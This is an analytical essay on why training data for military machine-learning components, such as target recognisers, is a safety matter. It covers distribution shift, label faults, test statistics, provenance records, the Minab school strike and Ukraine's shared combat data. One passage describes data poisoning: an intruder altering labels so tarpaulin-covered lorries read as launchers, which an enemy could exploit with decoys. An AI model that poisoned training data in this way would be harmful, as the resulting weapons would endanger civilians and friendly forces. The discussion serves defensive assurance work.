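# Training Data as a Safety Concern in Military Machine Learning: Provenance, Coverage, Labels and Synthetic Data

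## How learned components in defence systems depend on data

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers gather many inputs with the correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until it closely reproduces those outputs. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from this training, whereas an ordinary component follows rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use learned components in drones, missiles, aircraft and intelligence staff's software, usually alongside much ordinary code.

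If a conventional program confuses a lorry with a missile launcher, a programmer can find the faulty rule and rewrite it, but a learned component has no such rule. Its designers infer the intended behaviour from data instead of specifying and programming it, as *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains for aircraft. The data therefore serve much of the purpose of a written specification.

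The best-known military use is automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. In terminal guidance, a learned component steers a weapon over the last stretch of its flight by tracking the target in images from the weapon's camera. This is attractive partly because jamming the radio link to the operator does little to a drone that no longer needs it. *Benchmark II*, a report by Afina and Mannsperger for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes the same point about drones that navigate by a stored map. Intelligence analysts use learned components to sift satellite imagery, reconnaissance footage and intercepted communications. Decision-support tools propose targets or plans to a commander, and the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), gives them as an example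 of what the technology can offer. In flight control, learned components output manoeuvres. *A new take on modeling simulation for improved autonomy*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes how developers train such components in a simulator before moving them to a physical aircraft. Many other uses involve no weapon, such as predicting when an engine will need repair.

### One recogniser, from collection to use

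To build a program that marks military vehicles in images from a drone's camera, a team first needs pictures of such vehicles. One recent collection came from STORE, a European Defence Fund project whose partners filmed T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, howitzers and ordinary cars at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. They filmed from drones and from the ground, partly in snow and partly in rain. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,316 frames from 80 of these videos.

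A training example is a frame with a label, the answer that someone has to attach so that the algorithm has something to match. For a detector, the label is usually a box around each object and the name of its class. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes KIIT-MiTA, a public collection of military drone imagery with boxes in seven classes, including soldier, tank and vehicle. The STORE frames have 10,683 boxes. Even a correct box depends on a convention. The STORE labellers included a tank's gun barrel in the box, but detectors trained on civilian pictures sometimes left it out and scored lower even though they had found the tank.

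The next step is training, which adjusts the model, a function with millions of internal numbers called parameters. The algorithm runs a small batch of images through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, and computes a single number, the loss, that grows with the mismatch. It then works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, shifts each one slightly that way, and takes the next batch. Liezenga and colleagues mostly used batches of 16 images and went through their training set 100 times. Few teams start from random parameters. Most take a model that someone else has trained on a large civilian collection, such as the 328,000 everyday images of MS COCO, and fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller set closer to the task.

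A model can score well on its training examples merely by fitting their peculiarities, so developers keep some data back to test generalisation, which is success on examples from outside the training set. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) show the usual arrangement in *Beyond Benchmarks* with pictures of 93 dog breeds, a civilian dataset they used alongside military ones. They fine-tuned a classifier on 6,391 pictures, used 762 for validation (checks made during development) and kept 887 as held-out data for the final test. The classifier got 88% of the validation pictures and 90% of the test pictures right.

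Once the drone is flying, nobody labels the frames as they arrive, so there is no running measure of accuracy, and an error is found only if a person happens to check.

### What a test score predicts

Statisticians describe the source of the examples as a probability distribution, P, which assigns a probability to every combination of vehicle, viewpoint, weather, camera and label. The quantity that matters is the model's error rate over an endless stream of examples from P, which nobody can compute but a test can estimate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that, because the model is fixed by the time of the test, this amounts to estimating an average from a sample.

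The sampling error of such an estimate has a known limit. For n independent test examples, each marked right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ

|test error − true error under P| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 887 pictures and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.046. A score of 90% therefore implies a true accuracy of between about 85% and 95% on further pictures from the same source.

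Two conditions are easy to break. First, the test examples must have had no influence on the model. A team breaks this condition if it tries many models and keeps whichever does best on the test set, and the final score will then overstate the model's performance, sometimes substantially. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces this warning to a 1973 textbook. Second, the examples must be independent of one another, and frames from the same video are not. If all 3,316 STORE frames counted as independent draws, the margin for a right-or-wrong score would be 2.4 percentage points. If the frames within a video are so alike that each video amounts to one draw, there are only 80 draws and the margin is 15 points.

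The inequality contains no term for conditions in the field. Applying the test score there requires assuming that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Under that assumption, any new example could equally have been in the sample, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this interchangeability to justify trusting the score. If the drone meets a different distribution, Q, its performance may not fall, but the test score is no longer evidence that it won't.

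Suppose a recogniser is right 95% of the time on bare ground and 50% of the time in snow. On a test set with 5% snow pictures, it scores about 93%. In a winter campaign where half the frames show snow, it scores 72.5%, even though its parameters haven't changed. An engineer could calculate this drop beforehand from the two accuracy rates and the winter mix, but would need snow pictures to measure the accuracy in snow.

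Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In the snow example, the shift changes how often certain inputs occur, but a shift can also change what an input means. In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément give the example of a vision program that classifies people as combatants because they carry arms. That may work in one region and fail in another where civilians customarily carry arms, because images that could look much the same need different labels.

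Measurements on military imagery suggest that shift is routine. Alblas and colleagues used one general-purpose model to classify 289 images of vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model matches images with text and had no special training on these vehicle classes. It classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, and the team links the differences to video quality. The sample is too small to give the exact figures much weight, but a 43-point gap between videos from the same war is hard to attribute to chance.

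Liezenga and colleagues provide a stricter check, because the STORE footage is not public and no outside developer can have trained on it. They measured average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the labelled box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. The best civilian-trained detector, a version of RT-DETR, reached 29.3%. Fine-tuning it on VisDrone, a collection of drone footage from Chinese cities, raised its score on aerial views from 18.7% to 25.8% but lowered its score on ground views from 29.7% to 21.9%. Liezenga and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effects of viewpoint and location, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. Even so, their conclusion that training on data from the military domain is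 still crucial seems right.

Civilian-looking scenes also differ from region to region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army's research laboratory and others, starts from the finding that detectors trained on aerial images of one region often do poorly in another. The causes it lists include differences in road layout, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle.

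Engineers respond by writing down the component's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as terrain, weather, sensor, range and target types. The drone's ODD might be "daylight, no snow, open farmland, altitude between 100 and 400 metres, this camera, these six vehicle types". A team can then check whether the test data resemble these conditions and whether a planned mission falls within them. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, warn that a system that has passed its checks for the desert cannot count as checked for snow. They add that this limit matters more because allies will share many models and much training data.

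How finely to draw the ODD is a matter of judgement. German aerospace researchers applied a new method to a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions and got a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task (*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026). A drone can also fly outside its ODD. Software can watch for this, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three open-source tools and found a trade-off between how well a method detects a shift and how long it takes, which matters on a small aircraft with little computing power.

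### Sensors

Changing the sensor is one of the most drastic shifts. A visible-light camera records reflected light, while a thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. The word "synthetic" refers to the large antenna, or aperture, that the movement imitates, not to the data. Because each sensor measures a different physical property, the same tank appears as a patch of green paint in a visible-light image, a warm engine deck in a thermal image, and a scatter of bright points in a SAR image where its metal corners reflect the radio pulses.

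Labelled daylight photographs are of little direct use for training a radar recogniser. Even images from the same type of camera differ between day and night. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) criticise the KIIT-MiTA dataset for missing many real-world conditions, and use thermal and night-time imagery to fill part of the gap.

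### Why military data are scarce

An army that wants training images of another country's newest air-defence launcher usually cannot get near one. Alblas and colleagues' collection from public sources has about 50 images for each of 18 vehicle types, and most show the vehicle large, sharp and in the middle of the frame, which is seldom how it appears from a drone. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) similarly attributes the shortage to rare events, restricted equipment and little variety in public sources. The labelled footage that Ukraine now shares from its war eases the problem for some equipment.

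Even when data exist, they may be inaccessible. Afina and Grand-Clément describe records scattered among armed services, allies and contractors, some of them classified, encrypted, proprietary or never digitised. They add that data on engine maintenance or supply routes may be fairly plentiful, while data for identifying targets are not.

Fighting is also hard to document. Smoke and damage make images harder to interpret, sensors are lost along with the drones that carry them, and often nobody can inspect a wreck afterwards to confirm what it was. Arthur Holland Michel's 2021 UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns* warned that, because of such obstacles to data collection, autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in real use as they did in testing.

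Military training data can become obsolete because the enemy, unlike drivers passing a traffic camera, changes the look of its vehicles to avoid recognition. It covers them with nets, welds cages onto turrets and sets out inflatable decoys, and it does more of this once a recogniser proves effective. The distribution of field data therefore depends partly on the component itself, and a dataset that matched the front in spring may not match it in autumn. Many teams use simulated images to fill the gaps, but developers must add changes such as the cages to the simulator too.

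### Safety, performance and security

Performance is how well the component does its task, such as what share of the tanks it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Safety is the avoidance of unintended harm to civilians, friendly troops or the crew. Security is resistance to people who want the component to fail. A recogniser that scores 99% is still unsafe if the 1% it gets wrong are ambulances and its output triggers a weapon without further checks, whereas a mediocre one may do no harm if it only sorts photographs for an analyst.

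Afina and Mannsperger distinguish three kinds of test. Reliability tests check whether a system meets its claimed performance, robustness tests check how it handles inputs that differ from the training distribution, and security tests check how it handles deliberate attack. Each kind needs its own methods and expertise, and passing one gives only partial assurance about the others.

A single fault in the data can affect performance, safety and security together. Suppose nearly every training image of a tarpaulin-covered lorry is labelled "rocket launcher". Performance suffers because the recogniser raises false alarms on ordinary transport. Safety suffers because aid convoys also use tarpaulins and could be mistaken for launchers. Security suffers because an enemy who notices the pattern can cover worthless lorries with tarpaulins to draw expensive missiles. The labels may be wrong because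 a tired annotator misread a batch of images, or because an intruder altered the file, which is data poisoning. If the resulting files are identical, the same training run produces the same model from either.

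## Why a fault in training data counts as a safety hazard

Safety engineers call any condition that could lead to an accident a hazard, even if the accident never happens. A cracked fuse in a shell is one. A folder of wrongly labelled lorries hurts nobody while it sits on a disk, so it takes an argument to connect the folder to somebody's injury:

1. A learned component gets its detailed behaviour from its data, so engineers cannot trace its requirements to lines of code.
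2. Faults in the data therefore become faults in behaviour.
3. Tests built from the same data can miss those faults.
4. In a weapon, such faults can injure civilians, friendly forces or the operators.

If all four premises are true, armed forces should control training data as they control other safety-related parts. For a fuse, that means knowing who made it, keeping a record of each batch, inspecting samples and requiring approval for design changes.

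### What inspection misses

Engineers check ordinary software partly by reading its code and measuring how much of it their tests exercise. One strict measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that every condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) explain in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a US Navy safety paper, that such methods do not work on a trained component. A recogniser's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the training labels were good or bad. An engineer could therefore test every line without learning how the recogniser classifies a particular object, such as a tarpaulin.

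Testing every possible input is also infeasible, since a grey image of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10^1888 forms. The US standard MIL-STD-882E requires code-level analysis of the most hazardous software. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore conclude that a learned function in that class probably could not meet the standard.

Langford (2022) writes in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers must rely on the training examples to contain enough of the right patterns. One might object that a few bad military images should do little harm now that most teams start from a large pretrained model, which has already learned about edges, wheels and shadows from an enormous collection of civilian images.

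This argument is partly right, but weaker than it seems. The model learns general features from the large collection, but it may learn the difference between a launcher and a lorry from very few pictures. In the public-source collection described above, which has about 50 images per vehicle type, ten bad labels for one type would spoil a fifth of its training examples. Pretraining also adds a dataset that the army did not collect and often cannot examine.

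Not every fault in training data affects a model's behaviour. Labelling mistakes scattered at random push the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out, so they affect behaviour only sometimes, whereas systematic mistakes, such as those that all concern one kind of object, do affect it because they push the parameters in the same direction.

### What testing misses

Systematic faults also tend to go unnoticed in a held-out test. Suppose a team keeps back 1,000 images, 40 of which show tarpaulin-covered lorries, and the annotators who labelled the training data have labelled all 40 "rocket launcher". A recogniser that has learned the mistake is marked correct on all 40, while one that correctly identifies the lorries loses four percentage points. If the team chooses the recogniser with the higher score, it will choose the more dangerous one.

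Thorough field trials, on new scenes where somebody has walked up to each vehicle to identify it, would expose the tarpaulin fault. Record-keeping cannot replace such trials, because a perfectly documented dataset can still produce a bad recogniser. A tester might argue that this calls for better tests rather than paperwork about the data, and that if a weapon passes those tests, it doesn't matter where its training images came from.

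The difficulty is how many trials "thorough" would take. If some troublesome condition occurs in a fraction r of flights, the chance of missing it in n independent flights is (1 − r)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives

n ≈ 3/r.

Testers therefore need about 6,000 flights to have a 95% chance of meeting, at least once, a condition that occurs once in 2,000 flights, and a single encounter gives little evidence of how often the component fails in that condition. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, holds that nobody can test even a representative sample of the combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions that an autonomous system may face. That claim is too strong if taken literally, since a random poll of a thousand people can represent millions, but testers cannot draw a random sample of future battles.

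Knowing where the training data came from helps testers decide what to test. If the records show that every image of a howitzer came from one site in summer, the team can spend its limited flights on howitzers in snow. The US Air Force met this kind of problem in 2021, when an experimental recogniser did badly at a viewing angle that its training data had not covered. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends simulation, adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance in addition to field trials. Runtime assurance means monitoring the system during use and stepping in when it leaves safe limits.

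### Known unknowns

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same difficulty. He argued that autonomous systems will not only perform worse in the field than in tests, but also suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, he added that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique in how wide-ranging and unforeseeable their failure modes are.

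Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor whose software mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for people. Soldiers would know to watch for this error if it had shown up in testing, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

How far does the thesis hold? The word "inevitable" is easy to defend. If each use of a component fails with a small probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

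1 − (1 − ε)^n,

which approaches 1 as n grows. At one failure in 10,000 uses, a force that uses the component 50,000 times has a 99.3% chance of at least one. But the same formula applies to fuses and tyres, so it does nothing to set autonomous systems apart.

The argument therefore depends on whether failures are "impossible to anticipate". Nobody can predict which frame of which video will fool a recogniser, but an engineer can list kinds of failure beforehand, such as those caused by fog, glare, decoys and warm radiators. Published work already describes the radiator problem.

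Engineers can estimate how often they will meet kinds of situation missing from their list, though not what those situations are. The Good–Turing estimator, a statistical method that grew out of wartime codebreaking, divides the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. The result estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If 5,000 independent test scenes include 100 kinds that appear only once, about 2% of future scenes should be of a new kind.

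The estimate assumes that future scenes come from the same distribution as the sample, and an enemy trying to defeat the recogniser will make sure they don't. Holland Michel's thesis therefore seems close to right about deliberate deception, but it goes too far when applied to weather, terrain and sensors, where it could become an excuse. A commander who knows that the training data contained no fog can foresee trouble in fog, even if nobody can foresee which vehicle the recogniser will get wrong.

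### Training data and operating data

The failures that Holland Michel describes involve data that a system collects in use, not the data it was trained on. Kostopoulos (2019), in an earlier UNIDIR primer, *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, notes that an algorithm needs data for its training and again for each decision. Training data fix the parameters before the component enters service. Operating data are whatever the finished system then works on, including live sensor input and stored records such as maps and target lists.

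Bad training data change how every copy of a component responds to every similar input until someone retrains it. A wrong map or target record misleads even a perfect component, as it would ordinary software or a person working by hand, but correcting the record fixes the problem.

A strike in 2026 shows why the distinction matters. On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media gave a toll of 182. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base. A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates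 from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (The New York Times, 2026).

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes commercial satellite images that showed walls between the school and the base by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays CNN's report that the targeting systems contained warnings about outdated Iranian records, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

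Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and as of October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its own report. The accounts are consistent about the outdated record but differ more over how far to blame artificial intelligence. Planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data sources. Bloomberg's sources say that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

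Even if every learned component involved had been trained on flawless data, the record would still have listed a military site at the school's coordinates. No published account suggests that a recogniser mistook a current picture of the building for a barracks. An image classifier might have picked out the football field in a recent photograph, but somebody would have had to think of supplying that photograph, which is operating data rather than training data. A program can detect that a record is ten years old by comparing two dates, without any machine learning, and according to CNN the warnings were already there.

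So controlling training data addresses only part of the danger. A force could do this fully and still bomb a school if its target records are wrong. The same practices apply to those records, though. Every entry should have a date and a source, and analysts' corrections should be able to reach the list from which planners choose targets.

### Human approval, human error and delay

People approved the Minab strike, which is a problem for the most common objection to the fourth premise. The objection is that a faulty component can't hurt anyone if a human must approve each attack, because the component only makes suggestions.

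Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the approver has separate information and time to use it. In an invented example, a component wrongly proposes a target in 2% of cases. If the approver catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, 0.2% get through. An approver who sees only the component's own picture, with a box already drawn and labelled "launcher", might catch two in ten, and then 1.6% get through. Holland Michel described to Popular Science a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians. The soldiers who act on the rating would not necessarily know that it was wrong, and might have no time to check.

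In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla observes that nobody in the Iran campaign took the time to check the old data against the latest satellite images. Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery a targeter receives is "just the start" of the work. Arquilla also calculates that, at about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, each received just under three minutes of consideration. This point is less damaging, because many staff work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before, so the figure is a poor measure of how long anyone looked at a given file.

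In terminal guidance, human approval comes too early to help, because nobody can object if the software locks on to something else after the operator has handed over control. Nagy and Sivapragasam built their analysis around a fictional case of this kind, in which two robots carry hazardous packages towards one recipient. Near the end, an image-recognition network takes over the steering, in streets where other people look much like him from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. The case appears to be a guided weapon with the details changed. They recommend giving the learned function less authority and adding independent checks, and the human-approval objection is right to that extent. They also list the system's stakeholders, and the entry for the weapon's user reads "Assumes that AI system is safe".

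But people make terrible mistakes without learned components too, so perhaps we should compare these systems with human performance and not with perfection. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on flawed intelligence and killed three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin. A recogniser that made fewer such mistakes than tired analysts do would save lives, even if its training data had known faults.

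This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a component, but it is harder to meet because nobody seems to have the human error rate. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but calculating an error rate would also require the number of decisions and how many of the deaths followed from a wrong identification. A fair trial would test people and software on the same scenes, in the conditions of use, and score both against reliable labels. That requires most of the control over data that the objection was meant to make unnecessary. An average error rate can also hide the fact that a recogniser's blind spot recurs in every drone that carries it, while an analyst's affects only that analyst's files.

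The last objection is that checking the history of every image could take months, and in those months soldiers die for lack of the weapon, or the army shells a village with something less accurate. The enemy also keeps changing how its vehicles look, so an audit that takes half a year may approve a dataset that no longer matches the vehicles at the front. This objection weakens the comparison with a fuse more than any other, because even a good dataset goes out of date, while a good fuse design stays good for decades. A single approval at the start therefore can't be the right form of control.

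This is not a reason for armies at war to skip the control. Recording who filmed a vehicle, where and when, takes seconds at the time of filming and may be impossible a year later. Checks can also be more thorough where a mistake would kill someone than where it would ground an aircraft for an unnecessary engine inspection. An army in a hurry can first field a recogniser in the conditions its data cover, on a stretch of front with no civilians left, while its engineers go on checking the rest.

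## Provenance: where data came from and who could have changed them

The provenance of a piece of data is the record of who or what produced it, where, when and how, and of every change anyone has made to it since. A drone team starts such a record when it notes who filmed a vehicle, where and when. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for these records. PROV describes a history in terms of entities (an image file), activities (cropping it) and agents (the person or program that cropped it).

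Provenance is different from quality, which is how well the data suit their purpose, though people often confuse the two. Data can have one without the other. For example, a blurred picture of a haystack labeled "tank" may have a fully documented history. Data have integrity if nobody has altered them since a chosen moment, such as when the drone that collected them landed. They are authentic if they come from the source their owner names. A provenance record contains claims about both, but the record itself needs protection because a forger can write a detailed history for a picture made last week.

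### Two identical datasets

Suppose an army has two drives, each with 100,000 labelled images of military vehicles. The images on the first came from the army's own drone teams, with a full history of each one. An intelligence officer downloaded the images on the second from a forum, where an anonymous user had posted them. A technician finds that the two drives match bit for bit. Does it matter which one the engineers use?

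Training on either drive produces the same model, because the same files, code and random numbers give the same parameters. And because the technician knows that the drives match, whatever the army has established about the files on the first is also true of those on the second. If soldiers walked up to the vehicles and confirmed the labels, the labels on the downloaded copy are right too.

If the army had only the download, it would still get the same model but would know much less about it. A label is a claim about what stood in a particular field on a particular morning, and nobody can tell from the file alone whether the object under the net was a launcher or a wooden copy. Inspectors can find duplicates, odd pixel patterns and labels that contradict each other, but they will miss labels that are consistently false.

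Some rough numbers show how much the history is worth. Let t be the share of such datasets that somebody has tampered with, and d the chance that an inspection detects the tampering. If an inspection finds nothing, the remaining probability of tampering is

t(1 − d) / ( t(1 − d) + 1 − t ).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 20 datasets from anonymous sources has been tampered with, compared with 1 in 1,000 from documented sources, and that inspectors catch half the cases. After a clean inspection, the probability of tampering is about 2.6% for an anonymous dataset and 0.05% for a documented one. The same inspection result therefore justifies much less confidence in the anonymous dataset.

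The source of a labelled image matters when deciding whether to trust it, because the image is closer to testimony than to a mathematical proof. People judging testimony often have little to go on besides its source. Judging a proof by its origin instead of its merits would be a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy, because a reader can check each step.

The data's history also includes facts that the images don't show. The margin of error on a test score depends heavily on which frames came from the same video, as the STORE footage showed, and a team with the anonymous copy could only guess at that. The team also couldn't tell whether anyone had permission to use the images. It could still train a recogniser, test it on the team's own footage and report the score. That may be enough evidence to use the recogniser for sorting an analyst's photographs, but it is weak evidence for using it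 in a weapon.

### One image and its record

The table follows an invented image, a single thermal frame of a howitzer, through the fields that a useful record contains.

| Field | Entry for this frame | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and settings | Thermal camera, 640 × 512 pixels, firmware 4.2, automatic gain | Finding every frame that a camera fault affects |
| Place | Grid square, altitude 120 m, position estimated from landmarks | Comparing the data with the planned area of use |
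| Time | 3 February 2026, 06:40 UTC, frame 4,118 of flight 77 | Keeping a flight's frames out of both training and test sets at once |
| Collector | Code number of the drone team | Asking the team what it saw |
| Processing | Decoded from compressed video, cropped, contrast raised | Repeating or undoing a step |
| Labeller | Annotator 27, "howitzer"; reviewer 9 agreed; instructions version 3 | Rechecking one person's work |
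| Licence | National defence training; transfer abroad needs approval | Deciding who may use the frame, and for what |
| Versions | Added in dataset 1.4 | Finding the models trained on it |

In May, infantry reach the position and find that the howitzer is a wooden dummy. The dataset's editors change the label to "decoy" in version 1.6, keep the old entry, and note who changed it and why. They search by place and week and find 212 more frames of the same dummy from nine flights. Using the version field, they identify two recognisers that were trained on the wrong labels and are already in use on drones. Without the record, they would have to search the whole collection by eye for the dummy, and they would not know which drones to update.

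The camera and the drone record most of these entries automatically, but the entries can still be wrong. Jamming and false satellite signals corrupt a drone's position, which is why the entry above includes how the team obtained that position. The times and places of flights also help an enemy find the crews, so an army that shares its data has a good reason to remove some of the fields that a safety engineer most wants.

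### What hashes, signatures and inventories prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same result. For N files, the chance that any two match by accident is about N²/2²⁵⁷, or around 10⁻⁶⁴ for 5 million frames.

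Engineers can also hash the hashes in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the entire dataset. The owner can then show that a frame belongs to a set of 5 million by revealing only about 23 other hashes and none of the other images.

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since its hash was first computed. If an intruder altered the file before then, it will still pass every later hash check.

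A digital signature links a file to a source. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the result. This shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, although that person may have stolen the key. Some cameras now sign pictures as they are taken, under an industry standard for the history of media files called C2PA. But a camera can also sign a picture of a wooden decoy, and if an annotator labels it "howitzer" and signs the label, the signature is valid even though the label is false. Investigators can still use the signature to identify whose other labels to recheck.

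Dataset documentation can record information that no calculation can provide. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2021) proposed a datasheet modelled on those that describe the operating limits of even simple electronic components. It has questions about why someone made the dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Its weakness is that the dataset's makers answer the questions themselves. Longpre and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets for *The Data Provenance Initiative* and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

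An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, including the pretrained model it was built from and the datasets, with their versions, hashes and licences. Two widely used formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for models and datasets. The list helps users find out whether a bad component affects them. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web images that developers had used to train image generators. LAION withdrew it, but users of a finished model could tell whether they were affected only if they knew what it had been trained on. A bill of materials can't reveal a component that the supplier left out, whether accidentally or deliberately.

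### Ukraine opens its footage

Ukraine has been sharing combat data since the start of 2026 on a scale that makes these concerns practical. In January its government-backed defence technology cluster, Brave1, launched the Dataroom, a secure platform built on software from the US company Palantir. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian firms could use it at first because the data were so sensitive. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's launch notice, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, describes visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones, and a compulsory security check for applicants. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry adds that the images cover different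 weather, times of day and sensors, so somebody almost certainly recorded those fields.

On 12 March Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, also offered allies the chance to train models on "millions of annotated images" from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said that manufacturers would train models on a special platform without direct access to sensitive databases, Interfax-Ukraine reported. In April Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany.

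The platform is Avengers Labs, from the team behind Ukraine's battle-management system DELTA. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the platform's dataset at 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, mostly from DELTA. The ministry describes two common uses of models trained on this data. One is terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has picked. In the other, a drone goes to an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on it "in accordance with the mission logic".

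On 24 August, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed an AI partnership in Kyiv that promised Britain access to the data. Their *Joint Declaration of Intent* creates no legal obligations, but it commits both governments in principle to respect each other's sovereignty over data, to keep safeguards on data and exports, and to work on "joint assurance". Three days later, a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

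Under working terms that followed on 25 September, up to 12 British firms may train and test models inside the platform after passing Ukrainian export-control checks, but they cannot download the dataset, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already training there by then, and three of their products were in combat. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). She also notes that Ukraine had given allies training data before, but access to the training platform itself was new. Denmark joined on 18 November, also without direct access to the dataset (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark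 launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026)).

The published sizes are hard to compare because they use different units. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* reports over 6 million detections, which counts objects, and one frame may show several. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a US data-labelling company, is to use 500,000 hours (57 years) of privately offered drone footage from the war to train AI for drones. At one frame per second, the whole Avengers dataset would come to about 1,400 hours. Volume is a poor guide to value, and a buyer of such footage would also want to know who flew the drones, who had the right to sell the recordings, and how much of the material was labelled.

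### What leaves a closed platform

The announced terms protect Ukraine's data from its partners but do much less to assure the partners about the data. A British firm that trains its model on the platform leaves with new parameters and knows the dataset's name, its rough size and the types of target. But it can't look up who labelled a particular frame, and anonymisation may well have removed the location and the drone team's identity. British engineers who have to satisfy the provenance rule in JSP 936 will depend on records that stay in Ukraine.

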